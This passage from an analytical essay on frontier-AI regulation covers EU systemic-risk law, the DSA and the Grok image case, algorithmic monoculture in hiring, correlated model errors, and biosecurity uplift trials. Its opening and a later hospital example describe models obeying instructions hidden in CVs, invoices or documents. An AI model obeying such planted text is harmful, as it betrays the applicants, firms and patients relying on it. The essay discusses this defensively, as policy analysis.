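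On the third route, many products inherit the same flaw from one model. Suppose a model tends to obey instructions hidden in the documents it reads. One firm uses it to rank CVs, another to summarise patients' letters for clinics and a third to approve invoices. An applicant adds a line in white text telling the model to put her first, and a fraudster hides a similar instruction in an invoice. Each firm may notice a few odd results and add a filter, but none sees the pattern across all the products, and none can repair the model. Bengio and colleagues point out that a fault in a widely used model can spread to every application that depends on it, and that fixing it after deployment disrupts those applications.

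The supermarket that ranks applicants has duties under the AI Act as a deployer, but it can't see or remove the cause of the problem. This route to systemic risk also doesn't require an especially capable model, only a popular one. It therefore supports some duty on developers but gives little reason to limit that duty to the most capable models.

### The argument in law and politics

The European Union wrote much of this reasoning into the AI Act. According to Recital 110, systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, and can arise at any point in its life. Other conditions also affect these risks, including the model's autonomy, its access to tools, how the developer distributes it and how easily someone could remove its guardrails. Developers decide or at least influence most of these conditions, which helps explain why the Act places the duties on them. The last risk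 in the recital is a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city" or a whole field of activity or community.

In *General FAQ*, a set of answers from late 2024, the Commission also justified singling out the most advanced models because they push the state of the art and so may pose risks that nobody has met before. It added that the set of covered models could change as society adapts to more advanced AI, which suggests that a model covered at its release could later leave the top category.

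Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but they give a reason for legal duties that the five premises leave out. Many harms from AI fall on people other than the developer and its customers, so the developer doesn't bear the full consequences. A company that delays a release for more testing may also lose customers to a less cautious competitor. Even a well-meaning developer would therefore probably take fewer precautions than the public would want.

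In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature refers to advanced capabilities that may threaten the public. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, so a danger can count before the model has any customers. The legislature also expected that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk, so it evidently saw the current frontier as a starting point for regulation.

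The United Kingdom has no frontier AI law, and its parliamentary committees have been pressing for one. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee distinguish frontier AI from conventional tools because it can serve many purposes. They suggest that a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm may be necessary, alongside criminal penalties for people who misuse models, so they evidently see regulating models and regulating uses as compatible. Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, reports that the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants an oversight body for the entire AI supply chain. In its own report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), that committee looks for gaps in protection during design and development as well as in use.

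A person can accept most of the premises and still prefer voluntary measures. The UK AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body, warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks are now emerging "during AI development itself", but says that it does not seek to mandate requirements. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that signed ten principles for responsible development in December 2026. Such promises are quicker to obtain than a statute, but they don't remove the commercial pressure to cut corners.

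### Duties and objections

Each premise supports a different kind of duty, and the critics of regulating models do not all reject the same one.

| Premise | Duty it supports | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown abilities | Test the model before release and after major changes | Howard agrees that nobody can foresee every use, but thinks this excuses the maker |
| Very large harm | Limit strict duties to models that add substantially to such harm | Wang and colleagues stress the materials, equipment and skill an attacker also needs |
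| No regulated deployer | Apply the duties whatever the final use | Perault thinks existing law reaches offenders; Italy, France and Germany placed the risk in applications |
| The developer's early control | Add safeguards, secure the parameters, release in stages or withhold the model | Narayanan and Kapoor think models often lack the context to recognise misuse; Engler would give the responsibility to downstream firms |
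| Harm nobody can put right | Take precautions in advance | Perault prefers stronger enforcement; Kapoor and Narayanan put more faith in resilience |

Howard's objection does not really touch the first premise, because investigating is the sensible response to not knowing what a model will do.

The objection to the second premise has weakened for hacking, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves now see AI-driven cyberattacks as urgent. Biological weapons are a harder case because, as Wang and colleagues rightly argue, an attacker needs a laboratory as well as advice. Bengio and colleagues also find it hard to judge how much such material barriers still hold people back.

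The developer's early control is harder to defend than it looks, although developers do know far more about their models than outsiders do at first. According to Bengio and colleagues, they know what data they used and what safety problems arose during training, and the leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. Developers can also hold a model back. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, to allow time for capability assessments, before launching it publicly in July 2026.

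However, a developer that knows about a danger cannot always remove it. Narayanan and Kapoor's polite email to the payroll clerk would get past any reasonable filter, however much the developer knew about its model. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), which adopts the three problems of Anderljung and colleagues, also accepts that the harmfulness of frontier models is often highly contextual. It adds two more problems, which are that the risks are inherently difficult to assess and that developers do not follow best practices in governing them. These problems suggest that duties should cover how the company makes its decisions as well as what it does to the model.

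Some harm cannot be undone, such as the death of a patient while a hospital restores its records from a backup. A developer's decision to release a model's weights can also be irreversible, because the developer cannot recall the model once people have copied it. Resilience would reduce the damage in both cases, but it does not replace precautions. Bengio and colleagues recommend neither over the other, and describe resilience as one of several layers of protection, useful because the other layers will sometimes fail.

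### Explosives, engines and reactors

Governments already place duties on the suppliers of some hazardous inputs, even though others decide how to use them. Hydrogen peroxide bleaches hair and disinfects wounds, but in concentrated form it is an ingredient in homemade explosives. EU Regulation 2019/1148 generally bars its sale to the public at concentrations above 12 per cent, with some exceptions for licence holders, and requires sellers to report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. The law places these duties on sellers, who may not know what a buyer is planning, because bomb-makers would ignore any duty placed on them.

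The comparison with hydrogen peroxide fits deliberate misuse by an outsider well, including the idea of a threshold below which ordinary customers notice nothing. It differs in that chemists know what hydrogen peroxide does, so the seller doesn't need to look for unexpected properties. A bottle also runs out, whereas anyone who holds a model's parameters can copy them indefinitely. A critic could add that a model supplies knowledge, which democracies are more reluctant to restrict than chemicals. The failure of the first draft of Senator Feinstein's bill on bomb-making instructions is a fair precedent for this objection, though the bill concerned fixed text rather than a service that helps each customer with their own plan.

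Aircraft engines are a closer analogy for inherited flaws. Aviation regulators certify a type of engine separately from the aircraft. The engine maker has to show, for example, that the engine can cope with sucking in birds, and the aircraft maker must still show that the engine works safely in its own design. The engine maker has this duty even though airlines choose the routes.

An engine, however, has a single function, and engineers have spent decades learning how it fails. Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid particular harmful behaviours. A certificate for a general-purpose model would therefore provide much less assurance than one for an engine. Aviation software may be a more useful comparison. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes standards that require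 developers to document the software throughout its life so that authorities can audit it, and argues that these standards helped innovation by making liability more predictable.

Kierans and colleagues also draw on civilian nuclear power, where an accident could cost more than any company can pay. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the industry's liability at the insurance available to it, but the cap does not limit the damage. This supports the premise about harm that nobody can put right, since a right to compensation is worth little once the money has run out. Kierans and colleagues add that a nuclear operator remains liable for harm caused by outsiders if it failed to secure its plant, and they would hold AI developers responsible in a similar way. They admit that the sources and likelihood of catastrophe are less clear for AI than for reactors. This seriously weakens the comparison,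 because regulators can base a reactor's precautions on accidents that engineers know how to model.

### Electricity and computer chips

Nearly every crime committed with a computer also uses electricity and a processor. If contributing to harm is enough to create a duty, the argument might seem to give power companies and chipmakers the same duties as developers, which would be a good reason to reject it.

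Most of the premises fail for electricity. Engineers know what it does. It gives the stranger no skill he lacked, and the same current runs his laptop and the hospital's ventilators. A power company can't detect a cyberattack from a meter reading, and could prevent one only by cutting off the household. Electricity can cause fires and blackouts, but suppliers can do something about those hazards, and governments regulate them through rules on wiring, voltage and grid reliability. The argument therefore leads to roughly the rules that already exist for electricity.

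Duties on chipmakers are plausible, because developers need very large numbers of advanced chips to train the most capable models, few companies make them, and a chipmaker can refuse a sale. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, partly because of what buyers might do with them. A chipmaker can check its customers and keep records of sales, but it can't test for a model's hacking ability, because that ability doesn't exist until a developer has trained the model. The developer therefore has to test the model and build safeguards into it.

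The objection does show that the case for special duties depends heavily on how "contribute to very large harm" is interpreted, since a loose reading would cover spreadsheets. Anderljung and colleagues tried to avoid this by limiting their proposals to models that could pose severe risks to public safety, but they acknowledged that their definition was too imprecise for a regulation. A narrower reading would count only marginal risk, meaning the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with search engines, textbooks and weaker models. Supporters of special duties would then have to show that each new generation adds enough marginal risk, which gets harder as the weaker models improve.

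## The case that systemic risk comes from reach and interaction

Some critics accept that developers should have legal duties but think the AI Act defines systemic risk too narrowly. Under the Act, a systemic risk has to come from the abilities of the most advanced models. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that a fairly ordinary model can also endanger a whole society if enough organisations rely on it, or if it interacts badly with a social network, a bank or a police force. On this view, unfair ranking of job applicants could be a systemic risk if one model does the ranking for a large share of a country's employers.

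### Banks that fail together

The critics take their idea of systemic risk from finance, where it concerns failures that spread. A small bank that lends too much to one property company may collapse without endangering any other bank. But if other banks have lent it money, they lose that money, and some of them may fail too. Trouble can also spread between banks that hold the same investments, even if they owe each other nothing. When one has to sell in a hurry, prices drop and the others' holdings lose value.

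George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott, in a widely cited definition, describe systemic risk as the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system" rather than in its parts. An EU regulation of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, similarly refers to disruption of the financial system that could seriously damage the internal market and the real economy. Under these definitions, the danger depends on how many institutions share an exposure and how closely they are linked, so it can arise even if no individual bank is unusual.

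The AI Act instead starts from what a single model can do, and Hacker and colleagues think this contradicts decades of research on systemic risk. But lawmakers can give an old term a new meaning, and the Act does define "systemic risk", so the criticism matters only if the financial meaning covers serious harms that the Act's definition misses.

### What makes a harm systemic

Hacker and colleagues draw on definitions used in finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems to identify four dimensions of systemic risk: the scale of the harm, whether it is collective, whether it is reversible, and how unpredictably it spreads.

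Suppose that every hospital in a region uses record-keeping software built on the same model, and a fault in the model stops all of it on the same morning. The harm would be widespread and also collective, meaning that it exceeds the sum of the individual failures. If one hospital closes its emergency department, ambulances can go to another, but if they all close, ambulances have nowhere to go. Some patients may die, and that harm is irreversible. The hospitals may not have known that their different suppliers all relied on one model, which would have made the spread of the fault hard to predict.

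Hacker and colleagues also distinguish four levels at which such risks can arise.

| Level | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One model | Many organisations rely on it and inherit its faults | One model's bias affects hiring, lending and content moderation |
| Several models | Models with similar data or designs fail together | Trading models all sell at once and deepen a market fall |
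| Model and platform | A platform spreads what the model produces | A chatbot posts intimate images on a social network |
| Model and institution | An institution builds the model into its decisions | Police send patrols where biased records point, which entrenches the bias |

More capable models could make any of these worse, but none of the examples depends on a model being among the most advanced.

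### Three readings of "specific"

Article 3(65) of the AI Act requires a systemic risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Hacker and colleagues see three ways to read the phrase.

It could refer to a category of risk, such as cyberattacks, disinformation or bioterrorism. Older models pose risks in these categories too, so on this reading the definition might exclude most of what worried lawmakers.

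In the Act's definition of systemic risk, "risk" could refer to the level of risk, which combines probability and severity. If the most advanced models raise this level significantly more than weaker models do, the risk is specific to them, even though weaker models pose some of it. For example, the risk that a model helps novices make a biological weapon would qualify if the model helps them much more than its predecessors did.

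On the broadest reading, the risk only has to come from abilities that the most advanced models have, whether or not other models share them. Writing text is one such ability, so false or discriminatory text could count as a systemic risk.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer the broadest reading but conclude that the reading about levels prevails. That reading fits the Act's definition of risk and Recital 110, under which systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities. The broadest reading conflicts with Article 51, which ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and training compute, and with AI Office guidelines that exclude generic abilities such as producing text.

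If old and new models pose roughly the same risk, the risk is not systemic under the Act, however large it is. Hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots make with confidence, are a good example. Hacker and colleagues cite hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. Both models are long out of date, but this risk seems to shrink as models improve, which makes it hard to argue that the definition covers hallucinations. The only counterargument Hacker and colleagues see is that a better model's false statements are more convincing and so do more damage.

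They are more confident that large-scale discrimination qualifies, but their argument does not fully support that conclusion. Some of the studies they cite find less explicit bias in larger models, while others find more implicit bias. They therefore rely partly on the fact that people use the most advanced models more widely and trust them more. This is a good reason to worry about discrimination, but it is mostly about reach, which Article 3(65) treats separately from capabilities.

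The link to the most advanced models also creates what Hacker and colleagues call a "moving target problem". Suppose a model at the frontier in January runs thousands of hiring tools. By December, competitors have released better models and it may no longer pose a systemic risk in the legal sense, although the same employers still use it on the same kinds of applicants. The Commission defends the link on the grounds that society adapts to more advanced AI. That makes sense for hacking, because defenders can use the time to repair the flaws that an older model can find. It makes less sense for discrimination, which is no less harmful after a better model comes out.

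The Act also requires a systemic risk to have "a significant impact on the Union market". Read narrowly, this covers only economic effects, so a harm to dignity or democracy would count only if it also disturbed trade. Hacker and colleagues would rather delete the requirement, but if it stays, they prefer a broader reading in which fundamental rights are part of the legal order that makes up the EU's market. The Act's legal basis did not force lawmakers to include it, since the EU's law on online platforms has the same basis and no such requirement.

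Article 51 appears to cover any model with high-impact capabilities, but Hacker and colleagues argue that the model must also pose a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. Otherwise, a model with near-perfect safeguards would count as dangerous simply because it was advanced. This argument is awkward for critics who want the law to cover more, because developers could use it to contest their duties.

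### Grok and the Digital Services Act

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, built its chatbot Grok into X, the social network it owned. By January 2026, Grok was producing intimate images of people without their consent, some of which appeared to show children. Hacker and colleagues call the case a "nearly perfect example" of a model and a platform creating a risk together.

The model made the images, while X provided photographs of people to alter and an audience for the results. Without X, someone could still have harmed a person by making such an image on his own computer, but he would have had to find his own way to spread it. X's abusive users would have had to make the fakes elsewhere if the platform had not had an image generator.

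The AI Act's definition of systemic risk poorly fits the harm done by image models that "undress" people in photographs. Hacker and colleagues point out that models well behind the frontier can already do this, so it is hard to argue that the risk is specific to the most advanced models.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, fits much better. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies have to assess and reduce four groups of systemic risks:

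- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights;
- harm to elections, public debate and public security;
- harm to public health and to children, including gender-based violence.

Grok's images arguably fall into three of the four groups. The DSA does not define systemic risk beyond this list. It also has no equivalent of the "most advanced" test, so a platform with old technology is covered if it has enough users. The DSA deals mainly with content spreading from one user to another, while the AI Act deals mainly with a model's flaws spreading down the value chain into other companies' products.

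The DSA also leaves a gap, because its rules on systemic risk cover a model only when a large platform or search engine has built it in. They don't apply if a man uses a downloaded model to make intimate images of a colleague and emails them to her family.

Recital 118 of the AI Act is meant to connect the two laws. If a very large platform contains an AI model and complies with the DSA's rules on risk, regulators should presume that it has met the corresponding duties in the AI Act, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. Hacker and colleagues think this can work only if the company examines the model and the platform together. The developer would have to ask what its model might do on a platform that recommends content to millions of people, and the platform's operator would have to ask how the model changes each risk it already assesses. With Grok, one company could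 have answered both questions. This is harder when a separate company supplies the model, because each company sees only part of the problem.

Even so, the case does not show that a developer's duties must depend on reach. Training the model to refuse to produce any nude images, which Narayanan and Kapoor considered worthwhile, would have helped on X and elsewhere.

### Ten employers and one model

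The financial idea of a shared exposure also applies to hiring. Suppose ten employers each have a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a qualified applicant. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.1¹⁰, or 1 in 10 billion. If they all use one model that gives every employer the same result, the chance is 1 in 10.

| How the ten employers decide | Average number of wrong rejections | Chance that all ten reject her |
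|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Five share a model, five decide independently | 1 | 1 in 1 million |
| Two independent models, each used by five employers | 1 | 1 in 100 |
| All ten share one model | 1 | 1 in 10 |

The average is the same in every row, so an employer that checks only its own decisions would not notice a difference. Sharing a model concentrates the same number of mistakes on fewer people. With independent decisions, about 65% of qualified applicants get at least one wrong rejection, but almost all of them also get through at another employer. With the shared model, only 10% are wrongly rejected, but every employer rejects them.

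When many decision-makers use the same or similar algorithms, researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture", after the farming practice of growing a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel et al., 2022) measures its effect by dividing the share of people who fail everywhere by the share expected if the decisions were independent. In the example with one shared model, this ratio would be a billion.

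They then tested whether systems built from the same components fail the same people. On three datasets, sharing training data reliably had this effect. Sharing a foundation model gave mixed results, which surprised them. The results depended heavily on how they adapted the model to its task, and training only a simple layer on top of it produced more uniform failures than retraining the model itself. A firm that makes a recruitment tool may therefore have some control over whether the tool makes the same mistakes as its competitors, even if they all use the same model.

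Evidence from real hiring is rarer. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 3.4 million people who applied for jobs through pymetrics, which screened applicants for 156 employers using online games. For each position, pymetrics trained a model to recognise applicants who played like the employer's current staff. On average, the models recommended rejecting about 42% of applications. Among people who applied for ten positions, the models recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, which is more than independent decisions would produce.

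That 4% is only about 20 people, because 522 applicants in the data applied for exactly ten positions. But the researchers found the same pattern for other numbers of applications. They also ran a simulation with 939 applicants and 495 of the company's models. To get the risk of rejection by every model below 0.1%, applicants had to try 25 models, compared with 10 if the models had decided independently. No applicant was rejected by all 495 models.

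For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The companies' rejections closely matched what independent decisions would produce. The two datasets differ in the jobs and countries they cover, so the comparison is only suggestive. Bommasani and colleagues also had no independent measure of the applicants' suitability, so some of those every model rejected may have been poor candidates.

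None of the pymetrics models was a general-purpose model. This supports Hacker and colleagues, because it suggests that failures can be shared across employers without high-impact capabilities. But it also supports the case for regulating uses, because Bommasani and colleagues think such tools would probably be high-risk systems under the AI Act, so the law already has a category for them.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

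Employers could try to avoid the problem by buying from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that this is enough. The study compared the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random guessing. On another set of questions, most with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, against 13% for random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had made them.

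Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same CVs for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had chosen independently at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so error doesn't explain the whole difference.

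Those models date from 2024 and earlier, but the problem may remain. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors between language models used as judges and a different kind of AI system, built to make decisions. The correlation persisted in each company's more expensive models.

A more basic objection concerns what counts as independent, since two students who both fail the hardest question in an exam haven't necessarily copied from each other. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the data Kim and colleagues had used, allowing for the difficulty of each question and the appeal of each wrong answer. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed less often than expected. Nikhil Garg worked on both papers, so he is partly questioning his own earlier result.

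Jo and colleagues do not conclude that the models are independent. The only way to estimate a question's difficulty is to see how many models get it wrong, so if all the models share a blind spot, the question looks hard and the results don't show the blind spot. They found hardly any correlation when they analysed OpenAI's models alone, but they did find it once they added other companies' models for comparison.

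Why the models agree makes little difference to an applicant whom every employer rejects, but it matters more for the law. A duty on developers might help if the models agree because their developers used the same data, but it probably would not if they agree because some CVs are hard for anyone to judge.

### Whether concentrated mistakes do more harm

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that a shared hiring algorithm excludes more people. If there are 90 jobs and 100 applicants, ten people go without a job however employers choose. A shared ranking does not lead to rejection everywhere either, because once the first employer has hired the top candidate, the next can hire the runner-up. The example with ten employers assumes that none of them lowers its standard to fill a vacancy.

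This is a good objection to the claim that monoculture causes unemployment, but it is less persuasive about who becomes unemployed and for how long. If employers make independent mistakes, a good candidate rejected this month may well find a job next month. If they all keep using the same model, the same person may keep being rejected, and Bommasani and colleagues note that long unemployment itself makes later interviews less likely. Hedden and Raghavan accept that different people may lose out under the two arrangements, but they see no general reason to expect a shared algorithm to exclude a particular race or sex more often. They add that discrimination may be easier to detect when a single algorithm makes all the decisions.

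Monoculture can also lose information. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied a mathematical model in which two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the second firm hires the next candidate on the same list, which contains the same mistakes. Its own ranking would have added a second opinion.

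They proved that, under certain conditions, there is always a level of accuracy at which each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, yet both would do better if neither used it. At that level, a firm gains a little by switching to the algorithm, but its greater accuracy takes good candidates away from its rival, which loses more than the firm gains. This can happen without a sudden shock or a fault in the algorithm.

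The loss is probably modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on how much worse off such a hiring market can be and concludes that monoculture "seems to not pose a grave risk" to overall welfare there. Hedden and Raghavan also point out that one algorithm could combine many independent assessments and do at least as well as separate firms, although collecting them all might cost too much.

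These reassuring results are about hiring, where a fixed number of jobs limits the damage, but nothing similar limits break-ins to hospital computer systems. Suppose ten hospitals each have a 10% chance of using an AI agent that obeys instructions hidden in a document. On average one hospital is vulnerable, whether or not they share a model. But if they all share one, there is a 10% chance that a single malicious document works against all ten, and patients then have no neighbouring hospital to go to. This is much closer to banks failing together than the hiring cases are, and it is a better argument for treating widely used models as a source of systemic risk.

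### How wide a definition can be

If the law drops the link to the most advanced models, it needs another way to decide which risks are systemic, and the list could be long. For *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) searched academic databases, selected 86 documents from 1,781 and sorted the risks described there into 13 categories. Some of these, such as loss of control, security, discrimination and threats to democracy, also appear in the AI Act's preamble. Others include environmental damage, economic disruption, concentration of power, failures of governance, irreversible social change and harm to non-humans, which covers both animals and AI systems that might be able to suffer. The EU's Code of Practice specifies only four systemic risks.

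Uuk and colleagues quote the AI Act's definition of systemic risk but apply it to large-scale risks to society in general, and they searched for phrases as broad as "societal impact". They did not judge how plausible any of the risks were. Their taxonomy is a useful catalogue of what academics worry about, but a risk's inclusion is not evidence that developers should have a duty to reduce it.

A developer can test whether its model helps people break into networks, and change the model if it does. It is much less clear how to test whether a model will contribute to failures of governance, or what result would count as a pass. A regulator could hardly fine a company for failing to prevent something so vague, and the company could satisfy the duty with a few pages of general remarks.

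Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, thinks even the AI Act's present definition has this problem, because it extends the financial concept of systemic risk to a model's more speculative effects on society at large and leaves developers to decide much of what the term means in practice. Carey still supports regulating general-purpose AI and shares one of the critics' concerns, that a system may turn a model's systemic risk into actual harm yet escape close oversight because its use is not on the high-risk list.

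Hacker and colleagues offer a partial answer by separating the definition of systemic risk from the rules on who is covered. The law could recognise that many models pose systemic risks but place the demanding duties only on developers above some threshold, such as company size or tested ability, to spare small firms or save enforcement resources. This would clarify who has duties, but not what those developers have to do about discrimination or false information once their models are in thousands of other companies' products.

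Other laws already deal with some of these harms. The DSA covers large platforms, discrimination law covers employers, and the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems will cover hiring tools. A lawmaker could reasonably keep the Act's definition of systemic risk narrow and leave the other harms to these laws. But regulators and courts applying them mostly examine one company at a time. Discrimination law protects people only on particular grounds, such as race or sex, so an applicant whom every model rejects because of how she plays a computer game may have no claim under it.

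Even where the law applies, regulators can miss a pattern if they look only at aggregate figures. Under the usual US test, each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the most successful group's. The pymetrics data passed this test for racial groups when all positions were combined, but when Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, about 11% of positions failed it for Black applicants.

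They propose remedies mostly for public authorities. Agencies would monitor how many employers depend on the same vendor, and legislators would consider giving researchers access to vendors' data. A similar approach could work for general-purpose models. A developer that hosts its model knows roughly how many recruitment firms or hospital suppliers are paying for access. A regulator could require the developer to report those numbers without making it responsible for every hiring decision, and would then know where a single fault could do the most damage.

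## Whether the danger lies in the model or in its setting

In 2023, Italy, France and Germany argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI, while the AI Act's preamble ties systemic risk to a model's capabilities. The disagreement is partly factual, and researchers have run relevant experiments in biology, computer security and political persuasion. Most of these experiments measure what a model can do, or what a person can do with its help, and very few measure how much harm results.

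### Attempts, chances and losses

The expected harm from one kind of attack over a year is:

attempts × chance of success × loss per success

Suppose that 1,000 people a year try to break into hospital networks, that each has a 0.1% chance of success, and that a break-in costs the hospital £5 million. On average, one attacker a year will succeed. If a developer then releases a model that raises each attacker's chance to 0.3%, the average rises to three break-ins a year, costing £15 million. The model's marginal risk is the increase of two break-ins, or £10 million, a year.

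How much harm is added by tripling the chance of success depends on the other two numbers. If only ten people a year were trying, the same model would add one break-in every 50 years.

| Term | What a model can change | What others control |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | The cost and skill an attack requires | Motives, fear of arrest, the number of targets |
| Chance of success | Advice, working code, attacks that run without human help | Security updates, monitoring, access to materials, manual skill |
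| Loss per success | How fast an attack spreads | Backups, emergency plans, help from neighbouring hospitals |

The chance of success often depends on several steps. Suppose someone who wants to make a biological weapon has a 10% chance of working out a usable plan, a 20% chance of then getting the materials, and a 5% chance of then succeeding in the laboratory. Multiplied together, these give a 0.1% chance of success. If a model raises the chance of working out a plan to 30%, the total rises to 0.3%. But if suppliers also start screening their customers and cut the chance of getting the materials to 5%, the total falls to 0.075%, which is lower than before anyone had the model.

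Because the terms multiply, nobody can divide the harm neatly into the model's share and the setting's share. In this example, the model adds 0.2 percentage points when materials are fairly easy to get, but only 0.05 points when suppliers screen their customers. It is more useful to ask how much the harm changes when only the model improves, and how much when only the defences improve.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, brought this way of thinking into the debate over open-weight models. Their framework has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises. An analyst identifies the threat, assesses the risk and defences that already exist without open models, and presents evidence of the marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add. The analyst then assesses how hard it would be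 to defend against that added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, they found too little research to determine the marginal risk.

The result also depends on what counts as the world "without" the model. Suppose four developers release models one after another, and each model raises the hospital attackers' chance of breaking in by 0.05 percentage points. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds only half a break-in a year to what was already possible, yet together the four models have tripled the number of break-ins. Comparing a model with the previous one is the right way to decide whether a single release matters, but comparing it with a world that has no such models is better for deciding whether this kind of model needs regulating at all. People on the two sides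 of the argument do not always make clear which comparison they mean.

### Biology: plans and laboratory work

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. But a good answer to a written question may not be much help to someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

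*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the safety filters turned off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on harmless tasks that stood in for the steps of producing a virus.

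Only 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People with models did somewhat better at growing cells and got further through most of the intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

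The measured effect is small, but the trial is weak evidence that the true effect is small. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group would finish. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The participants also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so the trial left out some barriers a real attacker would face.

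Results are very different for tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 biology novices difficult questions and coding problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

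Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and the contrast between them probably owes more to the tasks than to the models. In the bioweapon example, it would mean that models have raised the chance of a usable plan far more than the chance of success in the laboratory. (The 4.16 can't go straight into that calculation, because accuracy on a set of questions is not the same thing as the chance of producing a plan that works.)

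Developers have mostly tested planning. In 2025, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for a hypothetical bioweapons acquisition. Some had only basic internet access, and others also had Claude. *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of the Future of Life Institute's comparison of AI companies, reports that the groups had only 8 to 10 people each and that Deloitte, an outside firm, did the grading. It lists no such trial at the six other developers it covers. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic found notable uplift, which contributed to its decision to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4.

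Anthropic ran further trials in 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 2*, the published notes on the results, reports that average scores for a written virology protocol ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 with Mythos Preview working as an agent. Protocols that people wrote with help from Mythos Preview still averaged 4.3 critical failures, fewer than the 6.6 with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

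In November 2026 the AI company Reflection used a comparison closer to the one Kapoor and colleagues had in mind. It asked whether its new model, Beam, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus more than Kimi K3 did, a model people could already use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that involved no laboratory work and produced no statistically significant result. Comparing Beam with Kimi K3 also leaves out any risk that Kimi K3 itself added.

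People who cite "no uplift" results are often relying on older studies. The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes several controlled studies that found little evidence that models helped beyond what the internet already offered. It also cites newer work in which frontier models could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus. Anthropic now treats several of its models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known biological weapons. The older results were probably right about the models they tested, but they are weak evidence about current ones.

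The evidence from biology supports both sides. Models have made expert knowledge much easier to get, which supports testing them and restricting some of what they offer. The laboratory trial supports Wang and colleagues' point that an attacker needs more than information, although nobody has published a trial of that size with 2026 models. Users with some university biology may be a greater concern than complete novices. The September review suggests that they could benefit more from models, because they ask better questions and can recognise bad answers.

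### Computer security: one network, three models

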